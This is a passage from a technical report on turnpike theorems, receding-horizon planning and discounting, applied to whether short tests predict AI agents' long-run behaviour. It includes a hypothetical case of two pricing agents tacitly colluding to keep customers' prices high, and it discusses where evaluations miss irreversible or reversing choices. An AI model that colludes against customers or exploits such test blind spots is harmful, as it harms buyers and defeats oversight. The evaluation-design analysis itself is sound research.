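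- A very severe penalty for low outcomes can matter at any horizon. In Guasoni and colleagues' counterexample, relative risk aversion at low wealth exceeds its value at high wealth by more than 1. If the risky asset is attractive enough, an investor who ignores this extra caution loses almost the whole certainty equivalent as the horizon grows. Keeping a constant fraction in the risky asset means selling safe assets after every loss, so wealth can fall very low even though a safe investment would have grown. At $r = 3\%$ and $\sigma = 20\%$, their condition holds only for investors who borrow to hold more than 122% of their wealth in the risky asset.
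- A rule that forbids certain actions is not a reward for final wealth. The theorem gives no reason to expect such a rule to weaken with the horizon.

Long horizons can also weaken harmful incentives. *Hedge and Mutual Funds' Fees and the Separation of Private Investments* (2012) finds that a long horizon reduces fund managers' temptation to trade privately against their investors' interests, though how long it must be in practice remained open.

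### How long is long enough

These results depend on growth. If the interest rate is zero, the investor with a floor at half of present wealth holds 50% of $\pi$ whether the horizon is one year or a thousand. Many AI agents carry no growing stock of resources from one task to the next, so the theorems give no reason to think that floors and fixed bonuses lose their influence on those agents.

Even when there is growth, it may be too slow to help. The floor's effect halves every 23 years at 3% interest and every 69 years at 1%. In *Portfolio turnpikes*, Dybvig, Rogers and Back (1999) proved general versions of the theorem but criticized its use because convergence often takes too long to be relevant.

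Bian and Zheng were the first to explicitly bound the gap between the investor's risky holding and the turnpike holding. They showed that in a market with constant expected returns and volatility, the gap shrinks at least exponentially as the horizon grows. *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models* (Yamamichi, 2025) extends this result to markets where interest rates and expected returns vary, for investors whose relative risk aversion tends to 1 or more. The guaranteed rate depends on how fast today's price of a dollar paid at the horizon falls as the horizon grows, and on how quickly the investor's utility comes to resemble one with constant relative risk aversion.

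Yamamichi measures the resemblance by comparing the wealth levels at which the two utilities have the same marginal utility. In the floor example, these levels always differ by $b$, and the error shrinks as $e^{-rT}$. If the difference grew like the square root of wealth, the theorem would guarantee only that the error shrinks as $e^{-rT/2}$, which would double the half-life to 46 years at 3% interest. In a class of models with varying interest rates, the same speed applies to the adjustments investors make in anticipation of market changes.

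Unlike a floor on final wealth, a requirement that recurs throughout the plan can affect the investor more as the horizon grows. Merton (1971) solved the problem of an investor who draws an income from the portfolio, including the case where spending must never fall below a minimum $m$ a year. Securing that minimum for $T$ years requires a reserve of $m(1-e^{-rT})/r$. If $m$ is 1.5% of present wealth and $r$ is 3%, the investor holds 98.5% of $\pi$ with a one-year horizon, 70% with thirty years and 52.5% with a hundred. A short truncated test would make this investor look almost unconstrained. By the same reasoning, a penalty that an AI agent faces at every step can matter more in a long deployment than in a short test.

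The equivalence between raising the stakes and lengthening the horizon also assumes that the investor fixes a utility for a distant date and plans backwards from it. Geng and Zariphopoulou (2024), in *Temporal and spatial turnpikes in Ito-diffusion markets under forward performance criteria*, study investors who instead fix a utility for today and update it as the market evolves. They update it so that expected utility stays constant under the best plan and cannot rise under any other.

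For these investors, the large-wealth limit and the long-time limit can differ. In one of Geng and Zariphopoulou's examples, the risky share at a fixed level of wealth tends over time to half the share that a very rich investor would hold at any given date. The passage of time affects the share in the same way as dividing wealth by an ever larger number, whereas lengthening the horizon in the floor example had the same effect as multiplying it. Evaluators who used a very high-stakes test to predict how much risk such an agent would eventually take with its present wealth would overestimate it by a factor of two.

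## Optimal plans that cycle, split or never settle

Most of the planners described so far approach one steady state or, like the long-horizon investor, one fixed rule, but a perfectly rational planner need not do either. In the warehouse example, the fixed delivery charge made the optimal plan cycle. Optimal plans can also cycle, or wander forever, in growth problems with diminishing returns everywhere and no fixed charges.

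### Any smooth rule can be optimal

Let $x$ be today's capital, $y$ the capital the planner chooses for tomorrow, and $V(x,y)$ the payoff for the period. Economists usually assume that $V$ is concave, which expresses diminishing returns. Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, proved that this assumption hardly restricts behavior if the planner is impatient enough. For any twice-differentiable rule $h$ that turns today's capital into tomorrow's, if the discount factor is small enough, some concave payoff makes $h$ the optimal policy.

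The proof starts from the answer and works back to the problem. Kaushik Mitra (1998), in *On capital accumulation paths in a neoclassical stochastic growth model*, sets out the steps and extends them to problems with random shocks. In a simple version, one first writes down the total that the planner should be maximizing, today's payoff plus the discounted future:

$$G(x,y) = -\tfrac12 y^2 + y\,h(x) - \tfrac12 L x^2.$$

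For any $x$, the best choice of $y$ is $h(x)$. Substituting it gives the value of being at $x$, which is $W(x) = \tfrac12 h(x)^2 - \tfrac12 Lx^2$. The payoff is whatever remains after subtracting the discounted future:

$$V(x,y) = G(x,y) - \gamma W(y).$$

A planner with this payoff follows $h$ by construction, but $V$ must also be concave. A large $L$ makes $G$ concave, but it also makes $W$ strongly concave, and subtracting $W$ makes $V$ less concave. Only a small $\gamma$ keeps the subtracted term from outweighing the concavity of $G$, so the theorem needs heavy discounting.

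The standard example is the logistic map, $h(x) = 4x(1-x)$, on states between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and $L = 40$, the recipe gives

$$V(x,y) = 4xy(1-x) - 20x^2 - \tfrac12y^2 - 0.01\left[8y^2(1-y)^2 - 20y^2\right],$$

which is strictly concave. (This payoff falls as capital rises. Mitra repairs that by adding a multiple of $x$ to $G$, which leaves the policy unchanged.) The optimal path is chaotic. A planner that starts at 0.3 is at 0.45 after eight periods, and one that starts at 0.301 is at 0.72. Neither planner makes a mistake or faces any chance event.

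A window test is still informative here, because the policy is stationary and the state keeps moving, so each period shows the rule at a new state. Evaluators who knew that the rule was a parabola could recover it from three exact observations. They couldn't forecast the state far ahead, since any error in measuring the starting state roughly doubles each period, but they could forecast how often the state falls in a given range. From almost any start, it is below 0.1 about 20% of the time.

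A late-start test is riskier here than in the warehouse. The logistic map has a steady state at 0.75, and a planner placed exactly there stays, so evaluators might wrongly conclude that they had found the turnpike. A planner placed at 0.76 is at 0.39 five periods later. Starting the test slightly off the supposed steady state reveals the instability, at least when it is this fast.

### How impatient a chaotic planner must be

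Mitra's formula guarantees a suitable payoff for the logistic map up to a discount factor of about 0.0107. That is extremely impatient if a period is a day. If a period is 25 years, a factor of 0.01 corresponds to 0.83 a year, which is less extreme but still very impatient.

The formula gives a sufficient condition, so it left open whether a more patient planner could follow the same rule. The economist Gerhard Sorger later showed that the discount factor must in any case be below 0.5. When the value function is smooth, a short calculation lowers the ceiling further. Let $s$ be the slope of the policy at a steady state. Differentiating $W(x) = V(x,h(x)) + \gamma W(h(x))$ twice at that state gives

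$$(1-\gamma s^2)\,W'' = Q,$$

where $Q$ is the curvature of the payoff along the policy. Diminishing returns make both $W''$ and $Q$ negative, so $\gamma$ cannot exceed $1/s^2$. The logistic map has a slope of −2 at 0.75 and a slope of 4 at its other steady state, 0. The second slope puts the ceiling at 1/16, or about 0.06.

Other limits apply to whole families of rules. A continuous rule with one state variable that has a cycle of three periods also has cycles of every other length, so economists asked how much impatience a three-period cycle requires. Sorger's *Period Three Implies Heavy Discounting* (1994) proves that, in strictly concave problems with one state variable, the discount rate must exceed 82% per period, which means a discount factor below 0.55. Two years later Tapan Mitra, and independently Kazuo Nishimura and Makoto Yano, found the exact limit:

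$$\gamma < \left(\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\right)^2 \approx 0.382.$$

This corresponds to a discount rate of 162%. The limit covers a general class of growth models, and a particular model can have a stricter one. *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model* (Deng, Khan and Mitra, 2020) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for one two-sector model, which also involve labor productivity and the rate at which capital wears out.

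Patient planners do not always settle. In *Nonlinear Dynamics and Chaos in Optimal Growth*, Nishimura and Yano (1995) constructed two-sector economies, with inputs used in fixed proportions in each sector, in which optimal paths are chaotic however weak the discounting is. Chaos can also occur without a cycle of period three.

This result is compatible with the discounted turnpike theorems, under which sufficiently patient planners converge. The theorems fix an economy and then raise the discount factor past a threshold that depends on that economy, whereas Nishimura and Yano start with a discount factor and choose an economy in which the optimal plan does not settle. If someone raised the discount factor in one of their economies without changing the technology, the theorems could still apply. An evaluator who knows that an agent has a discount factor of 0.99 therefore cannot tell whether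 it will settle without also knowing enough about its environment and rewards to compute the threshold.

In smooth problems with one state variable, the slope condition does limit how fast a patient planner can leave a steady state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the slope at the steady state can be no steeper than 1.005, so a small deviation needs at least 138 periods to double. The impatient planner's behavior at 0.76 was clear within five periods, but a patient planner could drift away from an unstable steady state so slowly that it would look settled throughout a test of fifty.

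### Two starts, two destinations

Suppose an AI agent runs an online marketplace that attracts no customers and earns nothing when it has fewer than ten sellers. Each month the agent can spend $1,000 on recruitment and gain one seller, or spend nothing and lose one. With ten sellers, the marketplace earns $1,000 a month after all costs, including the recruitment needed to replace sellers who leave. The agent has no end date and uses a monthly discount factor of 0.9.

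If the marketplace is $d$ sellers short, building it up is worthwhile when

$$\gamma^d > \tfrac12.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ this holds for $d$ up to 6. An agent that starts with four sellers recruits, because the plan is worth $629 today. With three sellers the same plan would lose $434, so the agent lets the marketplace close. One-month window tests from these two starts would support opposite forecasts, and both would be right. A tester who ran only one test and applied its result to the other start would make the wrong forecast.

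Truncated tests do worse. Starting with four sellers and no terminal value, the agent recruits only if the test lasts at least 27 months. In a two-year test it abandons the marketplace from either start, so evaluators would see no sign that the starting point matters.

The threshold also falls as the agent becomes more patient. It is five sellers at a discount factor of 0.88 and two at 0.92, and above about 0.933 the agent builds the marketplace from nothing. This is an example of the discounted theorem, under which a patient enough agent in a fixed problem ends up at the same destination wherever it starts.

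The marketplace has increasing returns, since the tenth seller is worth far more than the first. Growth economists study a smoother version, in which each extra unit of capital at first adds more output than the one before and later adds less. Bosi and Ha-Huy (2023), in *A multidimensional, nonconvex model of optimal growth*, credit W. Davis Dechert and Nishimura with showing that an optimal path then rises or falls steadily towards either a positive steady state or zero. The endpoint can depend on whether the initial stock is above or below a critical level, the *poverty trap*. If the first unit of capital returns more than the planner's impatience requires, so that $\gamma F'(0) > 1$ for the production function $F$, there is no trap and every positive initial stock leads to the same positive steady state.

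Bosi and Ha-Huy extend the analysis to several kinds of capital, where stocks need not rise or fall steadily. They track the *net gain of investment*, which is the discounted output that a set of capital stocks will produce next period minus what the stocks cost. Along any bounded optimal path, this gain converges to its highest level on that path, and the path converges to the set of steady states. The theorem does not require diminishing returns in production, but it does require concave preferences and a single output that the planner either consumes or invests at constant prices. Under these conditions, perpetual cycles are impossible, but the long-run outcome may still depend on the initial stocks.

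At the threshold, two different plans can be equally good, and economists call such a starting point a *Skiba point*. *Optimal management and spatial patterns in a distributed shallow lake model* (2015) computes several of them for a lake whose pollution varies from place to place. When one parameter exceeds about 0.727, a single steady state is optimal from every start. Below that value, there are several candidate steady states. One apparent Skiba point was spurious because a path to another steady state was better than both paths that seemed to tie. Satisfying the usual optimality conditions was therefore not enough to show which steady state the optimal plan reaches.

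Whether a short test can find a threshold depends mostly on how many variables describe the state. If evaluators of the marketplace agent know that there is a single threshold, they can locate it with four one-month window tests, halving the range each time. In the lake, the threshold is a boundary in a space of pollution patterns, and testing a few starting patterns would not map it. Even without discounting, the forecast can be harder to make when several stationary paths are optimal. Kolokoltsov and Yang point to work showing that an optimal path can then move from one to another.

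### Moves that the agent cannot take back

In Bosi and Ha-Huy's model, the planner cannot sell its capital, only let it wear out. This slows some adjustments, but the path still converges. A permanent commitment is a greater obstacle to convergence because the planner can never return to the states that came before it.

Kolokoltsov and Yang's theorems for Markov games show exactly where the argument fails. They assume that, whatever the current state and the players' actions, the next state's probability density is at least some positive minimum throughout the same region of states. If this minimum density adds up to a probability of $q$ over the region, the terminal payoff's influence on how the players rank states is multiplied by at most $1-q$ at every step, even without discounting. With $q = 0.1$, that influence falls below 1% of its original size within 44 steps.

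A permanent contract makes this assumption impossible to satisfy. The same region would have to contain only signed states for plans that start after the firm has signed, and only unsigned states for plans that start where the agent declines to sign.

The effect on a test can be permanent too. Suppose a purchasing agent must make an irreversible choice today between two suppliers. Both contracts earn $800 a week. Supplier A's contract leaves the firm with equipment that counts for $700 in the objective when the plan ends, while supplier B pays $500 at signing. An agent that doesn't discount chooses A in a truncated test of any length. Without an end date it would choose B, because it would never collect the $700. Discounting restores the policy result. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a week, the agent chooses B if the test lasts at least 34 weeks.

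Irreversible moves are also easy to miss because opportunities to make them may be rare. If a supplier has a 1% chance of offering a permanent contract each week, a five-week test has about a 5% chance of including an offer, and a two-year deployment has about a 65% chance. Seeing the agent sign no permanent contract in five weeks is therefore almost no evidence about what it would sign. Evaluators can make the agent an offer on the first day, but only for the kinds of commitment they have thought of.

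### A turnpike that moves

When the environment changes over time, the best place to be changes with it. Kolokoltsov and Yang's survey includes theorems for randomly changing environments in which optimal paths converge to a limit that itself varies. A version without chance is easy to solve. Take the undiscounted planner who pays $(x-1)^2 + u^2$, and replace the fixed target 1 with a known target $g(t)$. With no end date, its policy is

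$$u(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-s} g(t+s)\,ds - x(t).$$

The planner heads for an average of all future targets, in which nearer ones carry more weight.

If the target rises and falls once a year and the unit of time is a month, the optimal path does the same, but only 78% as widely, because the objective penalizes movement. This path is the turnpike, and deviations from it fade as $e^{-t}$, as they did when the target was constant. A planner that starts off the path therefore closes 95% of the gap in three months. But a three-month test covers only a quarter of the yearly cycle, so evaluators who assume a fixed turnpike might mistake a seasonal rise for permanent growth.

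Foresight creates a second ambiguity. Suppose the target is 1 today and will jump to 3 in a month. A planner at 1 starts moving up at a speed of 0.74, the same speed as if its target were permanently 1.74. The first move can't distinguish the two cases, but a slightly longer test can, because a planner that expects the jump speeds up, while one with the fixed target slows down. A jump five months away changes the starting speed by only 0.013, so a test this week would probably miss it. A test can reveal nothing about how the agent will respond to a change that neither it nor the evaluators foresee.

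### Other agents with plans of their own

Kolokoltsov and Yang's games are *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's loss is the other's gain. Besides the common region of states, their theorem on strategies requires that the players' optimal strategies change continuously with the future payoffs. Under these conditions, both players in a long game stay close to their stationary strategies until the last few steps. The theorem on states has further requirements, including a single optimal pair of strategies in each state. The probability of each state then settles down, though play may keep moving between states.

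A short test can give a poor picture of such a policy even if every move in the test is typical. Suppose the agent is meant to choose at random so that an opponent cannot exploit it. With conventional error rates, evaluators need almost 200 visits to the same state to tell a policy that picks an action 50% of the time from one that picks it 60%.

When the players can gain by cooperating, a truncated test can be wrong at every length. Suppose two firms each have an AI agent that sets a high or low price every week. Each firm earns $3,000 if both prices are high and $1,000 if both are low. If only one firm's price is low, that firm earns $5,000 and the other earns nothing. When both agents know which week is the last, a low price is the better choice that week whatever the other agent does. Neither agent can then reward the other for charging a high price the week before, so both charge low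 prices that week too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

Without an end date, each agent can charge the high price until the other undercuts it, and the low price forever after that. Undercutting gains $2,000 once and loses $2,000 in every later week, so neither agent wants to do it if its discount factor is at least 0.5. Customers then pay high prices indefinitely, although rational agents would have competed in a truncated test of any length. Charging low prices forever would also be an equilibrium, so evaluators could not tell which would occur even if they knew the payoffs and both agents' discount factors. A window test shows the prices that the agents charge, but not the threat of permanent low prices that keeps them high. To see how an agent responds to an undercut, the evaluators would have to control its rival's price and undercut once.

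## Agents that replan with a limited lookahead

The planners described so far mostly work out one plan for their whole horizon and follow it to the end. Real agents rarely do this, because long plans take a lot of computation and forecasts go stale. Many use *receding-horizon control* instead, which repeats four steps:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Find the best plan for the next $L$ steps.
3. Carry out only the first move of that plan.
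4. Observe the new state and plan another $L$ steps from there.

The number $L$ is the agent's *lookahead*. Grüne (2016), in *Approximation properties of receding horizon optimal control*, dates replanning with a limited lookahead to the 1960s. Engineers usually call it model predictive control, and similar methods are called "sliding plan" in economics and "rolling horizon" in operations research.

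Suppose the warehouse agent looks four weeks ahead and gives leftover pallets no value. In the steady state, it plans to order two pallets now and none in the next three weeks. It places the first order. A week later, it makes a new plan that ends one week later than the old one, so it orders two pallets again. The warehouse stays stocked indefinitely, although each plan would empty it if carried out in full.

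### Why the first move is enough

The warehouse's turnpike integer is four weeks, so the first move of each plan is also optimal for the endless problem. A receding-horizon agent carries out only the first move of each plan. So if the problem has finitely many states and actions and some discounting, an agent whose lookahead is at least the turnpike integer exactly follows a policy that is optimal for the endless problem.

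If an agent steers a quantity gradually, it only gets close to that policy, but its mistakes about the distant future barely affect its present action. For example, the undiscounted planner moves $x$ towards a target and is penalized for speed. If its forecast of the target for the next unit of time is 1 too high, its present speed is 0.63 too high. If the same error lies five units further ahead, its speed is only 0.004 too high. The agent will have replanned many times with newer information before those five units have passed.

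Control theorists have proved this fading for a broad class of problems. An error in the data for step $j$ changes the planned move at step $i$ by at most

$$\Gamma\rho^{|i-j|}$$

times the size of the error, where $\Gamma$ is a constant and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. Shin and Zavala (2021), in *Controllability and Observability Imply Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Dynamic Optimization*, derive such a bound from controllability and from observability, a stricter relative of the detectability condition described earlier. For nonlinear problems, *Exponential Decay in the Sensitivity Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamic Programming* (2019) gives conditions under which $\rho$ does not depend on the length of the plan. This matters because, as *Diffusing-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2020) warns, the decay can get slower as plans get longer, and a longer lookahead then helps less than the formula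 suggests.

Numerical tests show the same pattern. *Multi-Timescale Model Predictive Control for Slow-Fast Systems* (2025) finds that, in randomly generated linear problems, a modeling error's effect on the first move typically falls exponentially with the error's distance into the future. But a long lookahead cannot correct bad forecasts of the near future. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) varied the lookahead from 10 to 100 steps. As the lookahead grew, the error per step kept falling exponentially when forecasts were perfect, but fell and then levelled off above zero when they were moderately wrong.

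### How the loss shrinks as the lookahead grows

Grüne, Höger and Link (2025), in *Cost design for predictive controllers*, bound the total cost of replanning in this way. Measure costs relative to the best steady state, so that staying there costs nothing. Let $J_K(x)$ be the cost that the agent incurs in its first $K$ steps from state $x$, let $x_K$ be the state it reaches, and let $V_\infty$ be the lowest possible cost of an endless plan. Then

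$$J_K(x) + V_\infty(x_K) \le V_\infty(x) + K\,\delta(L),$$

where $\delta(L)$ tends to zero as the lookahead grows. In other words, if a perfect planner took over after $K$ steps, the total cost would exceed the lowest possible cost by at most $K\delta(L)$. The agent's long-run average cost is within $\delta(L)$ of the best steady state's.

The theorem requires a turnpike, a bounded set of states, and optimal costs that change little between the steady state and states close to it. The agent must also have an exact model of the world and solve each planning problem exactly.

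The proof compares the agent's plan with a perfect endless plan from the same state. Both spend only a limited number of steps away from the turnpike, so if $L$ is large enough, there is a step in the first half of the agent's plan when both are near it. At that step, the two plans could exchange their remaining moves with almost no added cost. Their costs up to that step must therefore be nearly equal, because otherwise the exchange would improve a plan that is already optimal. So the cost of each step the agent actually takes almost equals the amount by which that step reduces a perfect planner's remaining cost. The small error is $\delta(L)$, and it can recur at every step, which is why the bound contains $K$.

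With strict dissipativity, Grüne and his co-authors also prove that the agent approaches a neighborhood of the steady state, which shrinks as $L$ grows. The company owner who divides returns between consumption and reinvestment shows how quickly this can happen. Capital $k$ yields $5k^{0.34}$ each period, and the owner's utility is logarithmic and undiscounted. Every plan ends with the owner consuming everything, but the actual capital settles at these levels:

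| Lookahead in periods | Share of returns reinvested | Capital in the long run | Consumption lost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.4% | 1.43 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 1.97 | 0.25% |
| 5 | 33.7% | 2.20 | 0.003% |
| no end | 34.0% | 2.23 | none |

Each extra period of lookahead cuts the loss to roughly a tenth of what it was. In a problem where the influence of the end fades more slowly, an agent would need a much longer lookahead to reach the same accuracy.

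Related theorems relax the assumption that the world is exactly predictable and unchanging. *Robust Economic Model Predictive Control without Terminal Conditions* (2019) covers systems with bounded disturbances, and *Closed-loop performance analysis for economic model predictive control of time-varying systems* (Grüne and Pirkelmann, 2017) covers systems that change over time.

### Final moves that the agent never makes

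A receding-horizon agent can report its plan accurately to evaluators and still not follow the last part of that plan. In Grüne's example, the state doubles at every step unless the planner counteracts it, and it has to stay between −2 and 2. If the state starts at 2, every plan made by an agent without a terminal value ends at 2, but the state actually settles at 0.19 with a lookahead of 5 and at 0.006 with a lookahead of 10.

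The plan is a better forecast if the agent carries out more of it before replanning. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares language-model agents that plan one step at a time with agents that write a full plan and revise it only when needed. On well-defined data tasks, the full planners were as accurate and used fewer tokens. But an agent that carries out whole plans also carries out their exit phases. If the warehouse agent with a four-week lookahead followed each plan to its end, it would order two pallets every fourth week and earn an average of $200 a week instead of $800.

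### When the payoff lies beyond the lookahead

If the warehouse agent looks only three weeks ahead, it never orders anything, because no order pays off before its plan ends. It sells its remaining stock in three weeks and then leaves the warehouse empty. Each week it puts off the same profitable order, so it gives up $800 a week forever.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* how large such losses can become. They construct a series of forks where one branch leads to a reward just beyond the agent's lookahead and the other leads to none. The branches look equally good to the agent, and it breaks the tie by choosing the one without the reward. In 101 steps, an agent with a lookahead of 4 can miss 20 rewards that an agent with a lookahead of 5 would collect.

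A longer lookahead does not always help when the best long-run behavior is a cycle. *Economic model predictive control without terminal constraints*, by Müller and Grüne, gives an example in which an agent can wait at a cost of 1 per step or leave at a one-time cost of 1. After it leaves, its cost per step alternates between 0.8 and 1.1 (for one choice of the example's numbers), an average of 0.95. With a lookahead of 3, the total cost is 2.9 if the agent leaves now and 2.8 if it waits one step and then leaves. The agent therefore waits, planning to leave at the next step, but then it repeats the calculation and waits again. It waits forever at every odd lookahead from 3 upwards, including 101, but leaves at once with a lookahead of 100. Carrying out two moves of each plan before replanning solves the problem, because the agent then reaches the move at which it leaves.

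### What a terminal value adds, and what its errors do

Developers can make up for a short lookahead by giving the agent a terminal value for the state in which each plan ends. Often this is a *learned value function*, an estimate, learned from experience, of all later rewards. If the estimate were exact, a one-step lookahead would be enough for optimal behavior, because the terminal value would account for everything beyond that step.

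Even a simple terminal value can help a great deal. If the company owner with a lookahead of 2 values leftover capital at its steady-state shadow price, about 0.23 units of utility per unit of capital, capital settles at 2.23 instead of 1.43. If the price is 10% too low, capital settles at 1.89. With a lookahead of 5, the same error only lowers it to 2.22.

An error in a terminal value can also give the agent a goal that its designers did not intend. Suppose the warehouse agent looks three weeks ahead and assigns a value of $700 to each pallet it owns at the end of its plan. In the truncated test with that price, the agent ordered the maximum of ten pallets a week only in the last three weeks. The replanning agent orders ten every week, because each time it replans, the end of the plan is again three weeks away. Customers still buy two pallets a week, so after a year the shelves hold 392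 surplus pallets. An observer would reasonably conclude that the agent's goal is to accumulate stock.

No single price per pallet fixes this. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent orders nothing if the price is below about $618 and ten pallets if it is above. The terminal value has to reflect that only the first two pallets for each week will sell and the rest will sit in storage. But if the lookahead increases to four weeks, the agent orders two pallets even at a price of $700, because a week's storage makes surplus pallets unprofitable.

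Discounting alone gives less protection against errors in the terminal values. If every terminal value is wrong by at most $e$, then with discount factor $\gamma$ and lookahead $L$, each action's value is wrong by at most $\gamma^L e$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 10$, this bound is about 90% of $e$. Whether a longer lookahead corrects a bad terminal value therefore depends mainly on the costs and rewards the agent can foresee before the plan ends.

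### What a test much longer than the lookahead establishes

An agent's lookahead can differ from both its planning horizon and the test length. For example, the warehouse agent's objective might count ten years of profit while its lookahead is three weeks and the test lasts one year. The agent would then let the warehouse run empty. Evaluators could easily mistake this for indifference to later profits, but the agent just does not calculate far enough ahead to include them. It would behave the same way in a ten-year test, but extending its lookahead by one week would change its behavior.

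A fixed lookahead makes an agent easier to forecast. If the world, the terminal value and the lookahead stay the same, the agent solves the same problem whenever it returns to a state. Its policy is therefore stationary, provided it breaks ties consistently. If there are also finitely many states and no chance events, the path must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat from there. Once evaluators have seen the full state recur, they know the rest of the path, so in the warehouse two identical weeks in a row are enough to predict the weeks that follow.

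Such a test can include an exit phase only if the agent knows when the test ends and plans no further than that. Even then, only the last $L-1$ moves differ.

Even a long test doesn't show what the agent would do in states it never reached. It also can't show which rewards the objective contains beyond the lookahead, because the agent ignores them. Those rewards could start to affect its behavior if an operator lengthened the lookahead by giving the agent more computing time. An agent that keeps a growing record of its work may never return to the same state, so the argument from repetition does not apply to it directly.

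### How far ahead language models look

Language-model agents have no stated lookahead, so researchers have to infer one. Wang and his co-authors had agents answer questions by following links between facts, and added traps, which were first steps that looked promising but led to poor results. Agents that chose each step by its immediate appeal fell into the trap 56% of the time, compared with 18% for a planner that simulated three steps ahead, carried out one and replanned. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the methods performed equally well, so the difference came mainly from that step. Most of these experiments used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

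The planner in that study used a language model to compare and score simulated futures. By the argument about terminal values above, any systematic bias in those scores could influence the agent's actions for as long as it runs.

Models can also write about later moves without using them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, analyzed 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models playing four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. The maximum depth of a trace averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 moves across the models, counting moves by both players. Earlier research estimated 4 to 6 for humans, though by a different method. A formula that scored only the position after each candidate move predicted the models' choices better than one that also used the later moves in their traces.

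The researchers then edited the traces of three models. Removing all discussion of the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. When they restored only the passages about the move's immediate consequences, that share fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper passages as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

These results cast doubt on using a model's written plan to measure its effective lookahead. They do not show that the models' choices ignored the distant future, because a player who looks one move ahead but judges positions well can act as if it had calculated much further, just as an agent with an exact value function needs only one step of lookahead. The results also come from only one game and from models, such as DeepSeek-R1, that are well behind today's best.

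Agents that simulate the future with a learned model of their environment are also limited by that model. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that the useful lookahead of such models is no longer than their effective memory, and that small errors build up over a long simulation. If an agent's simulations become unreliable after ten steps, planning a hundred steps ahead may not extend its effective lookahead.

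## Whether language models discount the future consistently

An agent may pass up a distant reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to find it, like the step-by-step reasoners that fell into the traps Wang and colleagues set. It may also find the reward but give it little weight. The discounted turnpike theorems assume that each step of delay multiplies this weight by the same discount factor, and that the factor doesn't change over time. Researchers have begun to check whether language models discount the future this way, mostly by offering them hypothetical money.

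### How to fit a discount rate to choices

The standard instrument comes from experiments on people. It is a series of choices between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. Suppose a model prefers $100 now to $104 in a year, but prefers $106 in a year to $100 now. It is then indifferent at about $105. If $X$ is the amount at which it is indifferent after a delay of $T$ years, its annual discount rate is

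$$r = \frac{\ln(X/100)}{T}.$$

Here $r$ is 4.9%, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.952 a year. Researchers cannot tell from a single delay whether the rate is constant, so they repeat the choices at other delays. If an agent needs $105 after a year and its rate is constant, it should need $100.41 after a month and $127.63 after five years.

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They repeated every choice 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half the repetitions. For each model, they found the interest rate that best matched its choices and a reliability score that equals 1 when every choice fits that rate.

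The best-fitting discount rates ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reliability ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 and tended to be higher for newer models. Small changes of wording had little effect on the rates. When the researchers gave six of the models 36 different names for the user, the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in rates.

The results for separate delays are less uniform, as four of the models show:

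| Model | One month | Six months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-5 comes close to the constant discount rate that the theorems assume. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was lower over longer delays. It required about $102 to wait a month, which at a constant rate implies $346 to wait five years, but it required only about $157. Nine of the 16 models had their highest discount rate at the one-month delay.

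### A plan that reverses as the reward comes near

Rates that fall with delay are also common in people, and psychologists often describe them with *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward $A$ after a delay of $D$ days has the present value

$$\frac{A}{1+kD},$$

where a larger $k$ means more impatience. Under this formula, an extra ten days matters a great deal when the reward is close and very little when it is far away.

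Suppose a purchasing agent with $k = 0.05$ holds a supplier credit that it can cash for $1,000 on day 30 or $1,300 on day 40. On day 0, the first option is worth $400 to it and the second $433, so it plans to wait. On day 30, the $1,300 is worth only $867 to it, so it takes the $1,000. Its preference changes on day 17, although it has learned nothing new. An agent with a constant discount factor $\gamma$ would never reverse its preference, because on any day it would discount the later payment by the same additional factor of $\gamma^{10}$ for the ten-day gap.

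If evaluators ask this agent for its plan on any of the first 16 days, it will say that it intends to wait. It does intend to wait at that point, but it will change its plan and cash the credit on day 30. A window test that ends on day 16 would find the same plan every day, whereas a late-start test on day 30 would reveal the agent's choice immediately. If the agent foresees its reversal, evaluators might also be able to detect it early. On day 0, such an agent would pay up to $33 for a contract that removes the option of cashing the credit on day 30, which an agent with a constant discount factor would have no reason to buy.

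A hyperbolic agent departs from its plan because it ranks the same two outcomes differently on different days, whereas a receding-horizon agent does so because the end of its plan keeps moving. If a hyperbolic agent has no end date and replans at every step without foreseeing its reversals, its policy is still stationary under the same conditions as a receding-horizon agent's. A record of its actions is therefore better evidence of its policy than a record of its plans.

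Hyperbolic discounting is a bigger problem for the bound on the turnpike integer. That bound depends on rewards beyond a long horizon having little total weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step after the first thousand adds only 0.004 to the value of a plan. With the hyperbolic formula and $k = 0.05$, the first thousand steps have a total weight of about 79, and the next nine thousand add 46. The sum grows without limit as more steps are added, so no test is long enough to make the remaining weight negligible.

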